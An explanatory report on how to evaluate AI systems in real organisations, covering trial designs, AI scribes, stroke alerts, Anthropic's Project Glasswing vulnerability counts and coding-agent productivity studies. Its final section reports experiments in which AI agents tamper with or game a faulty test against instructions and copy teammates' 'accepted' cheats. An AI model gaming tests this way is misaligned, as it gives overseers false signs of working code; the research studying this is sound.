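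#### A second reading of the same X-rays

Using the same cases twice doesn't remove the problem either. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, then reported the same X-rays at least four weeks later with an AI-sorted list and AI-drafted findings. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. The mean time from the start of the session to the finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82.

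Every radiologist worked without AI first, so practice and any memory of the images favoured the AI session. The first reading was also part of routine work on the live list, whereas the second used a stored set. If the radiologists had shared the X-rays equally and spent four minutes on each without a break, the average report would have been ready after about 260 minutes, not 876. Most of the 794 minutes saved therefore probably came from gaps in the first session. Sridharan and colleagues warn against treating this measure as a patient's waiting time. Half the radiologists could have used AI first, and both sessions could have taken place under the same conditions.

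### Interference in a shared queue

Randomising individual cases removes the secular trend, because cases with and without AI arrive at the same time. But it works properly only if using AI on one case does not change the result for another. In a shared queue, moving one case forward delays others, which is a form of interference.

Suppose the manager draws lots to decide which half of the messages at the repairs desk the model will score. The clerk handles all of them, with flagged messages first. At nine messages an hour, the priority formulas give these mean waits:

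| Messages | No model | Trial: scored half | Trial: unscored half | Model scores all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 54 minutes | 11 minutes | 57 minutes | 11 minutes |
| All | 54 minutes | 51 minutes | 57 minutes | 54 minutes |

The trial would show the average message waiting about five minutes less with the model, even though introducing it for everyone would not shorten the average wait. Scored messages wait less because some of them move ahead of unscored ones. For dangerous messages, the trial would show a saving of 46 minutes when the real saving is 43.

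Interference can also hide a benefit. Suppose the model leaves the order of messages unchanged but shortens the clerk's work by 10% on the half it handles. The queue moves faster for everyone, so both halves wait about 34 minutes and the trial shows no effect on waiting. Yet using the model for every message would cut the wait from 54 minutes to 23. A trial like this can still measure the clerk's working time per message.

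*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to match how interference spreads. If messages share a queue, the manager should randomise whole queues. If colleagues teach each other to use the system, she should randomise teams. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues were concerned mainly that participants without AI may learn from those who have it, or secretly use a chatbot. Their remedies include blocking websites, scheduling the groups at different times, and offering an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to cheating.

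Randomising days keeps all of a day's cases in one group, but the groups can still affect each other unless the queue empties overnight. If it doesn't, flagged messages from an "on" Tuesday overtake messages left over from an "off" Monday. This may have exaggerated the 13-hour difference in reporting time in LungIMPACT, where X-rays often waited for more than a day. The manager could instead randomise whole weeks and leave the first day or two of each out of the analysis.

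Randomising sites prevents this kind of interference as long as the sites do not share staff or send each other overflow work. But there are usually few sites to randomise. If two of four sites get the model and one of those two happens to have the best manager, the comparison will favour AI no matter how many messages the sites handle.

### How a stepped wedge works

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the system and switches to it at a randomly assigned time. Evaluators compare each site with itself and with the others. The table shows mean waits in minutes at four repairs desks over five periods, with bold numbers for periods with AI. In this example, the AI has no effect, but waits at every desk fall by two minutes each period for other reasons.

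| Site | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | **98** | **96** | **94** | **92** |
| B | 100 | 98 | **96** | **94** | **92** |
| C | 100 | 98 | 96 | **94** | **92** |
| D | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 | **92** |

The ten numbers without AI average 98 minutes and the ten with AI average 94. The four-minute difference is a wrong estimate of the AI's effect because the periods with AI come two periods later on average.

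The standard model separates the trend from the effect of AI:

wait = overall mean + site effect + period effect + θ × AI + random variation.

The site effect accounts for some desks being slower than others throughout. The period effect is whatever raises or lowers waits at all sites in the same period. AI is 1 if the site has the system in that period and 0 if it does not, and θ is the effect the manager wants to know.

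Between periods 1 and 2, site A switches to AI and its wait falls by two minutes. The waits at the other three sites also fall by two minutes, so θ is zero. If the AI saved ten minutes, site A's wait would fall by 12 minutes and the others' by two, and the model would correctly estimate the AI's effect as ten minutes, while the naive comparison would give 14.

Drawing lots for the order of the sites matters because managers might otherwise start with the most enthusiastic site, or the one about to hire another clerk. The period effect would not account for an improvement at only one site.

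#### Sample size and within-site correlation

Cases from the same site tend to resemble each other, so 100 cases from one site give less information than 100 from different sites. The within-site correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between sites. In a trial that gives AI to some sites and not to others, with m cases per site, the number of cases needed is

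1 + (m − 1) × ρ

times as large as in a trial that randomises individual cases without interference. A stepped wedge often loses less, because each site also serves as its own comparison. The next table shows how much information 240 cases from four sites would give under the standard model, expressed as the equivalent number of individually randomised cases.

| Design | Sites very similar (ρ = 0.01) | Sites more different (ρ = 0.1) |
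|---|---|---|
| Randomise individual cases | 240 | 240 |
| Two sites with AI, two without | 151 | 35 |
| Stepped wedge, five periods | 103 | 87 |

The stepped wedge is better than the simpler comparison between sites if the sites differ a lot, but worse if they are much alike. The calculation behind this assumes that the differences between sites stay the same throughout the trial. If they change, the stepped wedge loses some of its advantage.

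More cases can't fully make up for having few sites. A chance event at one of four sites, such as a flood or a resignation, can distort the result however many messages arrive. *Increasing the feasibility, impact, and equity of the Medicare Annual Wellness Visit* describes a trial protocol with the same basic layout but 24 primary care practices, which switch in four groups of six over 15 months.

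#### Transition periods and effects that grow

Staff need time to install a system and learn to use it. Before the trial starts, the manager should decide how long this transition lasts and whether to exclude the cases handled during it. Counting them as cases with AI includes the problems of the launch in the measured effect, while excluding them measures only the effect once the system is running.

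The standard model also assumes that the effect appears immediately and stays constant. Suppose instead that the AI saves two minutes in a site's first period of use, four in the second, six in the third and eight in the fourth. In the four-site example, the standard model with a separate baseline for each site would estimate a saving of only one minute, which is less than the AI saves in any period of use.

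This happens because sites that already have AI serve as a comparison for those that switch later. Site A keeps improving as its clerk gets better at using the AI, and the standard statistical model treats part of that improvement as a background trend shared by all sites. The manager can avoid the error by estimating a separate effect for each length of AI use, but this requires more data, since only site A reaches a fourth period with AI.

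### The Houston stroke trial

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a stepped-wedge trial at four hospitals in the Houston area from January 2021 to February 2022. The patients had strokes caused by a blocked large artery, and doctors removed the clots through a catheter. The primary outcome was the time from the patient's arrival to the start of this procedure, called door-to-groin time.

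Software from Viz.AI analysed each patient's scan, usually within five minutes. If it detected a blockage, it alerted the whole stroke team by phone, and they could look at the images and message each other in the same app. The software ran silently at all four hospitals from the beginning, and the researchers switched on the alerts and the app at one hospital after another.

They decided against randomising patients because doctors in an emergency might not know whether to expect an alert or whether they could use the app. The hospitals were also reluctant to wait long to use a tool that the FDA had already cleared. With a stepped wedge, they could introduce it everywhere within the year.

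| Outcome | Without alerts (140 patients) | With alerts (103 patients) | Estimated effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median door-to-groin time | 100 minutes | 88 minutes | −11.2 minutes (−18.2 to −4.2) |
| Median time from first scan to procedure | 85 minutes | 72 minutes | −9.8 minutes (−16.9 to −2.6) |
| Median time from arrival to clot-dissolving drug | 30 minutes | 28 minutes | −3.5 minutes (−9.1 to 2.2) |
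| Functional independence after 90 days | 32% | 42% | Odds ratio 1.3 (0.42 to 4.0) |
| Deaths | 31% | 13% | Unadjusted comparison only |

The pattern is evidence that the tool saved time. Most of the saving came after the scan, when the alert arrived and several teams had to prepare for the procedure. The number of app users also rose sharply when each hospital switched on the alerts and then stayed high, which fits the assumption of an immediate, lasting effect.

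However, the 11-minute estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The main analysis adjusted for the hospital and for patients' age, sex and stroke severity, but not for time. Its interval is about as narrow as one would expect from randomising 243 individual patients. When Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues added a time trend in a sensitivity analysis, the estimate was almost the same, at 11.3 minutes, but the interval widened to 0.5 to 22.1 minutes. That analysis is closer to the standard model, although it assumes a straight-line trend instead of a separate effect for each period.

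Kelly and colleagues propose requiring a P value below 0.005 for new causal claims. The main result would pass, with a P value of about 0.002, but the result adjusted for time would not, at about 0.04.

On the planned schedule, patients with alerts arrived roughly six months later on average than patients without them, so hospitals that were improving by just under two minutes a month for other reasons would have produced the same 11-minute improvement. Times hardly changed among patients treated before the alerts began, but the reported P value implies a margin of error of about 1.7 minutes a month either way. A trend of nearly two minutes a month is therefore unlikely but can't quite be excluded.

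#### Four hospitals and a partly fixed order

All four hospitals belonged to one health system, and some doctors worked at more than one of them. A doctor who got used to faster teamwork at a hospital with alerts might have carried the habit to one without them, which would make the measured effect too small.

The researchers drew lots to order the first three hospitals but put the academic hospital last, because its many trainees needed more preparation. That left six possible orders. A randomisation test compares the actual result with the results that every other order would have produced, so with six orders its P value can't be lower than one in six, or 0.17. The reported P value therefore relies on assumptions about how patients and hospitals vary, as well as on the random order.

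The researchers allowed two weeks for the transition at each hospital but counted the nine patients from those periods in the group without alerts. This makes little difference, because even if each of the nine had waited 30 minutes longer than usual, they would have raised that group's mean by only two minutes.

#### Alerts, messages and untreated patients

The trial can't show how much of the saving came from AI, because the hospitals received the alerts, the image viewer and the group messaging together. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that doctors may also have responded faster just because they knew others could see the alerts and their response times. Isolating the AI's effect would have required giving some hospitals the app without automatic alerts. A hospital that wants to buy the whole package can still use the combined result.

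The analysis included only patients who had the procedure. If alerts led doctors to treat patients they would otherwise have missed or reached too late, the two groups would contain different kinds of patients. The software analysed scans both before and after the alerts began, so the researchers could have checked this by following every patient it flagged, treated or not. They would also have needed to count the time staff spent on false alarms and any delay for other emergency patients.

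The fall in deaths is too large for faster treatment to explain. At the earlier death rate, about 32 of the 103 patients with alerts would have died, but only 13 did. By the ratio that Thompson and colleagues used for stroke treatment, saving 11 minutes would have helped about three patients, not necessarily by preventing their deaths. Fewer patients with alerts had a blockage in the internal carotid artery (13% compared with 21%), which the researchers suggest may have contributed. The comparison also did not adjust for time, and all patients from the first four months, which began in a COVID-19 winter, were in the group without alerts.

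The result for functional independence is inconclusive because the confidence interval runs from less than half the odds of independence to four times the odds. A trial of 243 patients is far too small to detect the benefit expected from saving 11 minutes.

### AI note-taking at the University of Wisconsin

A stepped-wedge trial can also randomise people. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin used one to test software from Abridge that listens to a clinic visit and drafts the clinician's note. In the 24-week study, 66 clinicians received the software in week 1, 7 or 13 (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026*, 2026). *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the health system could not introduce the software to everyone at once but wanted to guarantee everyone access.

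Clinicians write their own notes, so the software has no shared queue to reorder. Each clinician takes the place of a site in the standard model, and the correlation between one clinician's repeated survey answers was expected to be 0.65. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 66 clinicians gave an 85% chance of detecting an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. A trial with two separate groups and one survey per clinician would have needed about 220 clinicians.

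Comparing clinicians with themselves was important here because, by chance, those who had to wait until week 13 for the software started with more burnout. They averaged 2.74 on a five-point scale, while the other two groups averaged 2.36 and 2.33. A simple comparison of clinicians with and without the software would have made the software look better than it was.

*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a scoping review, reports the main results. Burnout fell by 0.44 points. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, but its P value of 0.04 did not count as significant because the researchers had split the usual 5% threshold between the two primary outcomes. Clinicians spent about 21 fewer minutes (0.36 hours) a day on notes.

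The saving in after-hours work is less certain. Rethinking Clinical Trials reports it as 30 minutes a day, but the researchers had scaled each clinician's records to an eight-hour day, which produced some extreme values. For example, a clinician who saw patients for one hour and then worked for an hour at home would be recorded as working eight hours at home. When Afshar and Baumann excluded the top 3% of observations, the saving shrank to 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes, and was no longer significant. The saving in note time remained at 0.34 hours after a similar check.

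Every clinician had the software from week 13, so the second half of the trial had no comparison group. The evidence that the benefits lasted is therefore weaker than the trial's 24-week length might suggest. Burnout might have stayed low for other reasons, such as the end of winter. Afshar and Baumann found no clear change in the effect over time, but for the later weeks that conclusion depends on the assumptions of their statistical model.

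The clinicians also volunteered, knew whether they had the software and rated their own burnout. People who have been waiting for a new tool may report feeling better simply because it has arrived. This matters less for the note times, which came from computer records. The trial did not test whether patients got appointments sooner.

A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), instead randomised 238 physicians to one of two note-taking products or to usual practice. This design keeps a comparison group to the end, so it does not have to separate the effect of AI from a trend shared by everyone. But a third of the physicians go without the software for the whole trial. According to the systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, physicians with either product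 reported a lower task load. Across studies, however, the reviewers have low certainty that such software saves documentation time.

Before-and-after studies of note-taking software usually show benefits too. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a multicentre study, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Some of that fall could have happened anyway, because clinicians may sign up for help when they are most exhausted, and an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a better one. The randomised trials are better evidence that the software reduces burnout, but not that it does so by 13 percentage points.

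### Models that change during the trial

Unlike a drug, an AI system can change suddenly during a trial if its supplier updates it. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found during a cybersecurity study that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update. The researchers no longer had access to the earlier version.

Kelly and colleagues recommend fixing the model version for the whole trial. The manager should ask for a contract that fixes the model, its instructions, safety filters and connected tools, because a change to any of them can alter the results. However, the supplier may replace that version before a long trial ends, and the results will then apply to a system that is no longer available to buy.

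If the supplier won't keep the version fixed, the fairness of the comparison depends on who receives the update and when. Paskov and colleagues note that an update can leave the comparison fair if it reaches everyone with AI at the same time. The trial then measures the effect of access to a changing system rather than the effect of one version.

In a stepped wedge, the timing of a model update also affects the estimate. Suppose the original AI model saves 10 minutes at each of the four repairs desks, and an update doubles the saving to 20. If the update arrives at the start of period 4, the standard statistical model with a separate effect for each site estimates a saving of 13 minutes, which neither version produced. If it arrives at the start of period 5, when every site has AI, the estimate stays at 10 because the statistical model treats the extra improvement as a secular trend.

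The Wisconsin researchers could not control updates to the note-taking software and received no notice of them, so every two weeks they checked for changes in the share of notes written with the software, time spent on notes and work outside working hours. While some clinicians were still waiting for the software, the researchers compared changes between those clinicians and the ones who already had it. If the difference was significant, they would look for a cause.

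Afshar and colleagues' pilot with 20 clinicians before the trial shows how such monitoring can miss a problem. Staff simplified the note template and removed a list of the diagnoses entered during the visit. The accuracy of diagnostic coding fell from 79% to 35%, then recovered to 80% after they restored the list and retrained clinicians. During this time, use of the software fell by 6.8 percentage points and clinicians spent 0.43 hours longer on notes, but the confidence intervals for all three monitored measures were consistent with no change. The researchers found the problem by manually reviewing 797 visits.

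A manager should therefore check the quality of the work directly, as well as how much people use the system and how long they take. If she controls when each site receives an update, she can give it to two randomly chosen sites a few weeks before the others and compare waits at those two sites with waits at the rest.

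## Measuring AI agents by finished work

An AI agent carries out multi-step work with tools and limited supervision. It might find a bug in a program, fix it, test the fix and submit it for approval. A supplier can count the tasks an agent completes, but the organisation benefits only from the work that people accept and use. An agent can easily produce more than they can check.

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) describes a team that can draft four changes a day, review five and integrate nine into its product, so it finishes four a day. If agents double its drafting to eight, it finishes only five, a 25% increase, because review becomes the bottleneck. It can finish eight only if review capacity also rises to eight. Until then, the review queue grows by three changes a day. After 20 working days, 60 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 working days.

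### Four measures of finished work

Suppose the housing association buys an agent that reads a tenant's message, chooses a trade, books the visit and writes the reply. Staff must approve each case before the booking takes effect. In one week the agent handles 200 cases and staff approve 160. Within 30 days, 16 of the approved cases need correcting, including six that staff cancel.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Repairs desk |
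|---|---|---|
| Finished items | Items that people accept, put into use and do not reverse within a set period | 154 |
| Human attention per accepted item | All staff time on the agent's cases, including rejected ones and later corrections, divided by the number accepted | 10 minutes |
| Age of the review queue | How long the items still awaiting review have waited | Median 2 days, oldest 9 days |
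| Rework within a set period | Share of accepted items that need correcting within, say, 30 days | 10% |

Staff spend six minutes checking each of the 200 cases and 25 minutes on each of the 16 corrections. That makes 1,600 minutes for 160 accepted cases, or ten minutes per accepted case. A manager who timed only the checks would report six minutes. To compare this desk with one that has no agent, she should add the time staff spend handling the 40 rejected cases by hand.

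The age of items still in the queue matters because the average wait of reviewed items leaves them out. If reviewers pick the short, easy items first, that average can stay low for months while the difficult ones remain unreviewed.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers.

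On May 22, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 23,019 suspected flaws. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to maintainers and knew of patches for 97. In the mailing-list message *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes the same counts and puts the number of projects at 281. Anthropic's (2026) latest counts are for November 2.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
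|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |

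Backlogs grew at every stage that needed people. Suspected flaws that nobody had reviewed or reported rose from about 20,000 to about 28,000. The gap between confirmed flaws and those reported after review grew from about 1,260 to 4,150, though some of the flaws in that gap were duplicates or already known. Reports without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to 4,460.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), identified human capacity to check, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only flaws that maintainers had already patched, and the rest could take much longer.

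Patching went faster where companies were fixing their own code. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies not having to go through volunteer maintainers. The two sets of flaws probably also differed in difficulty, but the contrast fits the explanation that the open-source results were limited by patching capacity rather than model quality.

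#### The share patched after a fixed number of days

Maintainers had patched 6% of reported flaws by May and 12% by November. These shares are hard to interpret because many of the reports were recent. Suppose maintainers always patch 40% of reports, exactly 60 days after receiving them. If Anthropic sends 500 reports a month for four months, maintainers will have patched 400 of the 2,000 by the end, or 20%. If it sends 3,000 in the fourth month instead, the share is 9%, although maintainers have worked just as fast.

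A better measure counts only reports that have had enough time:

share patched within 90 days = reports patched within 90 days of being sent / all reports sent at least 90 days ago.

In the example, the same measure with 60 days gives 40% in both cases.

Anthropic does not publish this share, but its totals give a rough upper limit. According to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), the dashboard counted 421 patches in early September. By then, all 1,596 reports from May were more than 90 days old. Even if all 421 patches were for those reports, maintainers had patched at most 26% of them within 90 days. The limit would be somewhat higher if some of the 1,596 reports were duplicates, and Anthropic may have missed some patches.

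In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the usual 90-day window for fixing a flaw had barely begun, it was probably unaware of some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason was fair at the time. But if no more than about a quarter of the reported flaws had known patches after 90 days, it doesn't fully explain the delay.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's public ledger includes patch dates only for flaws whose details it has revealed. By convention, developers reveal a patched flaw about 45 days after the patch and an unpatched one after 90 days. Recent flaws with public details are therefore more likely to be patched than recent flaws overall, and an outsider who used only those would overestimate the share of flaws patched. Anthropic could avoid this problem by publishing how many reports it sent each month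 and how many led to a patch within 30, 90 and 180 days.

Even a patched flaw is not quite finished work, because users are safe only after they install the patch. The dashboard doesn't count installations.

#### Doubts about the counts

In June, security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that there was "something fishy about the data". He also objected that Anthropic refused to release details and expected people to trust it.

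The small number of patches is less suspicious than he thought, because the reports were so recent. Anthropic also had a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Instead, it publishes a hash of each reported finding, a code that anyone can later use to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the details. But a hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, so outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic for most of the totals.

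*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in November, compared with 629 on the dashboard. *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis by KIberblick, attributes the difference to definitions. The 217 are findings with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. The larger number is closer to a count of finished work. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, and that Anthropic's confirmation rate of 94.2% covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed.

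The firms count a flaw as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so the 94.2% rate does not measure how often maintainers accept reports. According to VulnCheck, maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Those reports came from a newer scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers, so the rejections do not contradict the 94.2%. Anthropic explained in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it could review only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates itself.

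Severity ratings also affect how much attention each report gets. Garrity reports that among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An inflated rating moves a report ahead of others in the maintainers' queue. According to KIberblick, curl's lead developer spent hours in May checking five supposedly confirmed findings and ended up with one low-severity flaw. If maintainers recorded such hours, Anthropic could calculate the human attention per patched flaw, which neither the dashboard nor its critics report.

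### AI coding tools and software delivery

Researchers have studied the same problem in software companies, where developers submit code in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews before merging them into the product. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). In February 2026 it reported on a second trial, whose data it calls unreliable (METR, 2026). Two large field studies followed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 718 companies, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 802 developers at one company.

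| Study | AI tools and period | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, first trial | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, February to June 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer with AI (2% to 39% longer) |
| METR, second trial, developers from the first | Agents such as Claude Code and Codex, from August 2025 | Tasks took 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, second trial, new developers | The same | Tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
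| Chen and Stratton | GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, several model generations up to March 2026 | Agents raised pull requests by 23%, with no significant rise in finished work |
| He and colleagues | Cursor and Claude Code, including Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, up to April 2026 | Merged pull requests per developer roughly doubled, and so did the load per reviewer |

None of these studies covers models released after April 2026.

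#### Why METR's second trial broke down

In both METR trials, developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. This worked well in early 2025. By late 2025, some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but would take him 20 hours. Lower pay also discouraged people from joining.

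The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks it probably underestimated the time saved. Tasks were also hard to time because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If a developer starts an agent, spends 50 minutes on another task and then checks the result for ten minutes, an hour has passed but the task has taken only ten minutes of her attention. Evaluators should record both the elapsed time and the time the developer spends on the task.

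METR (2026) also surveyed people about how much AI tools increased their speed and the value of their work around March 2026. METR considers surveys useful but flawed, because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Neither the survey nor the trials measured how much finished work reached users.

#### More code, but little more finished work

Chen and Stratton measured finished work using data on about 300 million work events, including the issues and larger projects that teams marked as resolved. Companies adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare early adopters with those that adopted later or not at all.

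| Change after adoption | Assistants that suggest code | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12% (not significant) | 30% |
| Pull requests | 5% (not significant) | 23% |
| Resolved issues and projects | Small and not significant | Small and not significant |

For agents, the data rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, which is about half the rise in pull requests. Review seems to be why finished work did not keep up with pull requests. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. The issues did not become larger or harder, judging by the researchers' predictions of how long each would take to resolve.

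This is the best evidence that agents' output can grow faster than finished work, because the same companies supplied both measures. Agents may still have been useful, since the data are compatible with a 10% rise in finished work, which would be worth a great deal to most companies. The comparison also assumes that early adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other companies.

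#### Doubling the target measure

He and colleagues studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that merged pull requests per engineer should double within a year. The company placed no limits on AI use and nearly reached the target in April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing with experience. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

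Each reviewer also handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but with twice as many changes, that still means about twice as many reversals.

The two field studies are compatible. Slower and stricter reviews held back delivery at the companies Chen and Stratton studied, while the company with the target automated much of its checking. The study by He and colleagues also measured merged changes rather than resolved issues, so it can't show that customers got twice as many improvements. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable case.

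Agents may not have caused the change in review, however. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents began contributing to their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity. Awan attributes this to a general trend. But the comparison group may have used AI privately, in which case the study could miss part of AI's effect.

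#### Defects that appear later

Counting only the rework done within 30 days would miss work that builds up slowly. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that AI coding tools raised the number of code-quality warnings in open-source projects by 30% and the code's complexity by 41%. Neither is a defect in itself, but complex code is harder to change, so someone else may have to do the extra work a year later. The paper also cites evidence that maintaining AI-assisted code falls mainly to experienced core developers.

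The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data from Faros, a company that sells software for monitoring development teams. Across 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. This is a warning sign, but there was no comparison group, so the rise could be part of a long-term trend unrelated to AI.

Comparing agents' pull requests directly with people's can also be misleading. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that agents' changes merge faster but are less likely to be reviewed. They may merge faster because they are simpler, because they get less review, or both. A manager should compare similar tasks over equal follow-up periods.

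### Job interviews measured by hires

Software studies rarely follow work to its final result, but a hiring experiment did. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. In every group, recruiters assessed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire.

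The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The firm randomised 67,056 applications, and the main comparison covers the 53,660 in the AI and human groups, as the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) explains. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reprints the results for all applicants:

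| Outcome | Increase with AI interviews |
|---|---|
| Job offers | 12% |
| Job starts | 18% |
| Still employed after 30 days | 17% |

Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. The increases are relative, so an 18% increase means 118 job starts for every 100 in the human group. The firm got more hires per applicant, and because starts and 30-day employment rose by almost the same proportion, people hired after AI interviews were about as likely to stay 30 days as those hired after human ones.

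Retention for 30 days is still a short-term measure. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hired workers were no less productive. They link the gain to more consistent interviews, which collected more information relevant to hiring. A similar experiment, *Better Together* (2025), had data only on later interview results and whether candidates listed a new job on LinkedIn after five months, so it couldn't establish whether AI interviews led to better hires.

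eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, and that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. Whether AI saves human attention depends on the length of the interview. If a recruiter would spend 20 minutes interviewing an applicant and five reviewing the interview, having AI conduct it would save her 15 minutes, even though the review would take ten. If the interview took only five minutes, AI would save no time.

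The experiment may overstate what the firm would gain by using AI for everyone, because applicants in both groups competed for the same jobs. An extra offer in the AI group could leave one fewer for the human group, which is the same kind of interference as in a shared queue. This matters less if the employer is always looking for more staff, as many call centres are. Randomising whole job postings would avoid this interference, but with the 48 postings that ERE reports, the result would be much less precise.

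### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's results, so testing them one at a time can miss problems that arise in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads between agents.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was faulty and failed every correct solution. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code specially to pass them. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. An agent that broke the rules to pass the faulty test was counted as cheating.

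Vaid used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna in most of the experiments, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In a team, agents could open a file containing their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check labelled this code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model he tested, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

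A tester who had measured a cheating rate of 7% would expect about one cheat in a team of 16 agents. At that rate, there is a 69% chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round. If the check accepts that agent's code and the other 15 see it, about 14 of them would also cheat.

Vaid then varied what agents saw:

- After a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents copied the cheat instead of 96%.
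- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated.
- A sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. Without it, four of 68 team agents with an empty record did.
- An honest agent's warning in the team chat cut cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but only to 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

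Agents seem to treat the label partly as permission, but many also copied rejected cheats, which still showed them how to pass a test that no correct solution could pass.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because cheating and cheating neighbours both became more common in every round. The result also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem used in the networks.

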